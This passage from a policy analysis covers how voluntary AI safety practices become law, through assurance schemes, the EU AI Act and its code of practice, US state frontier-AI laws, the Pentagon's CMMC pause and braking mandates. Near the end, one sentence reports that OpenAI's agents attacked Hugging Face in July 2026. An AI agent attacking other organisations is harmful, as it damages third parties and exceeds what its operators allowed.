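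Other certificates examine the product. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a test of finished applications such as chatbots. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* distinguishes this test from BSI's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The test includes the deployer's data, instructions and safeguards, so it could reveal mistakes that a test of the underlying model would miss. The hospital would need both kinds of check, because a test result goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and a good management system should ensure that the hospital notices the change and orders a new test. The hospital could also ask what assurance level the developer had reached.

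### A profession of AI assurers

Deployers also need to know whether the person testing their system is competent. In June 2026 the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. Its members include BSI, the national accreditation and measurement bodies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium plans to produce five things in its first year:

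- a framework of the skills that AI assurers need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assurers need to see
- recommendations on data standards and on making UK qualifications compatible with those abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

The consortium's work on what information assurers need may be the part that matters most to deployers. A hospital can give an assurer access to its own systems, but only the developer can provide details of the model. If the consortium specifies what an assurer needs, hospitals could copy those requirements into their contracts.

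The consortium's planned outputs are voluntary, and it will not certify anyone in its first year. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes them as groundwork for a later certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditors. Some members have a commercial interest in the result. BSI, for example, sells AI assessments and is helping to define the skills assessors need.

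### Small firms and the risk of stopping early

Many costs of a safety practice don't shrink with the size of the company. If an outside test costs £20,000, a company with 1,000 staff pays £20 per employee and one with ten staff pays £2,000. Free templates cut some of these costs. The Australian guidance includes templates for an AI policy, a risk screening and a register of AI systems. But a company can fill in a template quickly and never look at it again, so a programme should check a few entries against what the company does.

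Price is probably not the only obstacle to certification. A basic Cyber Essentials certificate costs a few hundred pounds, yet few of the smallest firms have one. The new discount is expected to reach about 6,000 businesses, roughly 0.4% of small and medium-sized firms with employees. A separate £7 million grant may do more for each firm it reaches. techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) reports that the grant offers some suppliers of pledge signatories free certification and an adviser, which helps firms that don't know how to make the changes.

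Requirements should be proportionate to what a company does with AI. AI Forum New Zealand suggests that organisations only trying out basic tools start with a simple policy and staff training. The UK's purchasing rule exempts small jobs involving little personal data, such as driving lessons for ten people. But the number of employees is a poor guide to risk. A five-person company that runs scheduling agents for 50 hospitals could do far more harm than a large retailer that uses AI to write advertisements.

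Companies can stay at an easy first stage indefinitely. Twelve years after the launch of Cyber Essentials, about two-thirds of certificate holders stop at the basic level. The share that went on to the higher level, Plus, was 32% in the year to June 2024 and 33% two years later. The scheme doesn't require anyone to move up, but its managers can tighten the basic level's requirements. They did this in April 2026 and gave existing applicants six months to adjust, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials*.

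A programme for AI deployers could tie its later stages to the permissions a company gives its AI. A hospital, for example, might begin with a policy, a register and an agent that only suggests appointment times. It would have to pass an outside test before letting the agent move appointments by itself, and a stricter one before letting it move urgent ones. A small clinic whose agent only made suggestions could safely stay at the first stage for years.

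## When should voluntary steps become law?

A safety practice is ready to become law once companies have shown they can carry it out and enough qualified people can check it. Legislators usually can't wait for proof that the practice prevents accidents, because getting that proof can take more than a decade.

Supporters of voluntary programmes see them as trials from which legislators can learn which practices to require. Critics think they give politicians an excuse to delay a law or never pass one.

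### Do voluntary programmes prepare for law or delay it?

If supporters of voluntary steps are right, we should see laws copy practices that companies have already tried and leave out the ones that failed, and companies that took part should comply sooner than others. If critics are right, we should see opponents of a bill cite the pledges as a reason not to pass it, and countries with strong pledges should legislate later than similar countries without them.

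In 2024 the UK government reportedly planned a bill to make companies' voluntary AI commitments binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) called the Seoul commitments a good starting point, but warned against simply copying them into law because some don't translate easily into legal requirements. For example, a law that used the Seoul wording would let each company choose its own limit on risk. The institute wanted Parliament to leave technical details to expert bodies, which could update them more easily.

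Two years later, the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill. The pledges may have made a law seem less urgent, but ministers could also have held back to attract investment or avoid a dispute with the US.

A voluntary programme can do good even if it delays a law. Suppose that, with a programme, six of ten developers adopt external audits in 2026 and a law makes the other four follow in 2030. That gives 24 company-years of audits by 2030 (6 × 4). Without the programme, two developers adopt audits in 2026 anyway and the law arrives in 2028, which also gives 24 (2 × 2 + 10 × 2). A two-year delay therefore cancels out the programme's benefit, and a longer delay makes the programme harmful overall. The programme also does harm if the voluntary audits are much weaker than the legal ones.

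### The EU's code of practice

The EU passed its law first and then used a voluntary code to explain how to comply with it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They produced three drafts before the European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

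The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the code creates no new legal duties. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

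Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list. xAI objected to the code's copyright rules and signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

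Signing is weak evidence of what a company does, as Mistral's missing safety framework shows.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that broke the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes, or remove a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

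These powers make signing more valuable, because a signatory knows which practices the Commission will look for. Meta, which has not signed, has to persuade officials that its own methods are good enough. The code is still voluntary, but a company that ignores the issues it covers now risks a penalty.

### The AI Act's moving deadlines

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI and added new bans. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates.

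| Date | What begins | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for new models | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for older general-purpose models | Same |
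| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires a company that sells hiring software to manage the risk of errors and bias, and the standards were supposed to explain how. Without them, the company might pay for tests that officials later reject. Some countries had also not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules.

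The argument against delay is that someone rejected by a biased hiring system gets no help from the new rules for another 16 months. Companies that prepared on time also spent money that their slower competitors could put off spending. And if companies learn that rules are postponed when standards aren't ready, those that help write the standards have less reason to hurry.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start a few months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The final amendment uses fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but the standards may not be ready in time.

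### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned several voluntary practices into law for companies that train frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws follow the same template. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggests that, without a federal statute, they may be becoming a national standard in practice.

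| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual external audit | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |

These laws are the best evidence that voluntary practices can prepare the way for legal requirements. Anthropic published its first safety framework two years before California made frameworks compulsory. According to LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework, carry it out and update it every year. The framework must cover the risks of models that a company uses only internally, which some voluntary frameworks had neglected.

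Illinois required audits before most developers had adopted them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the US to require third-party audits of large AI developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The six companies that signed the White House Accord that September were therefore partly promising to do early what Illinois would soon require of large developers.

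An Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and an edited version of the report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards.

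The audit checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The penalties are small for a large company. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under EU law.

California's new laws on validating auditors could produce a list of competent firms before 2028, which may help Illinois decide who is qualified to audit. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move beyond companies' own reports towards outside verification.

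Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so developers still have to plan for these laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

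Congress could also make similar rules nationwide. In late October 2026 it was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. Illinois has prepared for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state will list any federal requirements at least as strict as its own, so that companies can satisfy both by meeting the federal ones. The Accord leaves open whether its measures should become law.

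### Phasing through contracts: the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme

A government can also make a safety practice compulsory for its suppliers without passing a law for everyone. The US defence department does this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a missile part.

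These companies already had to follow a set of 110 security requirements, but for years the department mostly relied on their word. CMMC was supposed to replace trust with evidence in four phases:

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Companies assess themselves and report the result | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessors certify many companies | Suspended |
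| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessors check the most sensitive work | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The requirements apply to all relevant contracts | Suspended |

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended phase 2 and all later milestones, four months before phase 2 was due to start. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that a task force had 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures". The department told its contracting officers to remove outside certification from new contracts, and from existing ones at the next opportunity, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

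Cost was the main official reason. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a government estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress in November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 (almost $40,000 per employee) for preparation, repairs and the assessment.

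There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who said in May that the programme had around 100 but needed thousands. If, for example, 60,000 contractors each needed a certificate every three years and one assessor could complete ten assessments a year, the programme would need 2,000 assessors. With 100, it could certify only 1,000 companies a year, and those assessors could charge high prices.

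The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most respondents were affected contractors, so this isn't a neutral poll. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but phase 2 was still on hold in mid-November.

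Many companies carried on anyway. In MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78% of the companies surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it, while 22% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments and so has an interest in these numbers. Companies may have continued partly because large contractors can set their own deadlines, and only 23% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors.

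A company that lies in a self-assessment to get paid by the government can also be sued. In November two related defence suppliers agreed to pay $13 million to settle such a case. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the government had accused them of lacking security controls and submitting inaccurate assessments, although the government didn't identify any data breach. The threat of a lawsuit makes false reports riskier, but officials still have to discover them.

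An AI programme could avoid some of these problems by starting with fewer companies. Illinois' revenue threshold probably covers at most a few dozen developers, so the state needs far fewer auditors than CMMC does. If it later required audits of every company that uses AI agents, it could face the same shortage of auditors. The Pentagon's task force also concluded that labelling sensitive information more precisely could reduce the number of companies that need certification. An AI programme could similarly require outside tests only for agents with dangerous permissions.

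### Automatic emergency braking becomes a legal requirement

Carmakers' 2016 pledge to make automatic emergency braking standard led to a binding rule. In 2021 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to set minimum performance standards. NHTSA issued them in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029, 13 years after the pledge, to comply.

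The rule requires more than the pledge did. According to Carrier Management (2025), a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. It must also brake for pedestrians, including in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

The voluntary stage helped here because researchers could test the systems that carmakers had already installed. David Harkey, who heads an insurers' safety institute, said the institute had asked for the rule's pedestrian standard after finding that existing systems worked poorly in the dark. But he also told Carrier Management (2024) that waiting until 2029 was unnecessary.

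The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that the 62-mile-per-hour requirement was unrealistic. NHTSA had already made small corrections to the rule, including one to a pedestrian test, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the lawsuit and a freeze by the new administration left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect.

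On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 1 September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline remains law for now because the public still has 60 days to comment on the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

NHTSA says the technology has improved more slowly than it expected, and that 2025 models still struggle at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to sell cars that fail the standard. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), a safety group calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. If NHTSA's original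 estimate is right and no carmaker meets the standard early, a two-year delay could lead to roughly 720 more deaths over time. The real figure would probably be lower, because some cars will meet the standard before they have to.

### What should trigger a law?

Legislators can decide in advance what would turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. They have four main options:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
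|---|---|---|
| A date | Companies and auditors can prepare | Politicians can postpone it |
| A participation rate | Responds to what companies do | Companies can sign up without doing the work |
| A serious incident | The public is likely to support action | Someone may already have suffered harm |
| Proof that the practice works | Avoids useless rules | Can take many years |

A participation rate can trigger a law in two ways. The law could take effect once 80% of developers have adopted a practice, which would stop the rest from free-riding but give companies that dislike the law a reason to keep participation below 80%. Or it could take effect if fewer than 80% have adopted the practice by a deadline, which would let companies avoid the law by cooperating. Under the second rule, the Seoul commitments would have triggered a law in February 2025, since only about 11 of the 20 signatories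 had published a framework by then.

Incidents have often led to new rules, but not always. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required US plants to report their toxic releases, and the nuclear regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House responded with a voluntary agreement. A law written in a hurry may also cover only the kind of accident that prompted it.

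Requiring proof that a practice works before making it law is the best protection against useless rules, but that proof can come very late. The main studies of Responsible Care's outside certification appeared more than a decade after it became compulsory. AI would change a great deal in that time. For most practices, evidence that companies can carry them out at a reasonable cost and that auditors can detect failures should be enough for a first law, provided that legislators review the results later.

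Setting a date for voluntary steps to become law is probably the best default, because those who want a delay then have to argue for it. But dates slipped for the EU's rules for high-risk AI and for CMMC, and may soon slip for automatic braking. The official reasons were missing standards, high costs and slow technical progress. Some of these problems depended more on governments and standards bodies than on the companies that had to comply.

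Governments could therefore set deadlines for their own work. Illinois, for example, could publish qualifications for auditors by March 2027 and check that September whether enough firms meet them. If too few did, audits could still begin in January 2028 for the developers with the most capable models, and a year later for the others. Starting with some developers would protect the public better than postponing every audit, and companies that had prepared would not have wasted their money.

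Testing a step voluntarily before making it law suits incident reporting and audits. It works less well for a rule on holding back dangerous models, because a company that tries this alone may lose its lead. Legislators might have to require it without a full trial, although companies and regulators could rehearse who decides and what evidence they need. A rule in one country could also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, which is a reason for the UK to include the issue in the AI agreement it hopes to reach at the November 2027 G20 summit.
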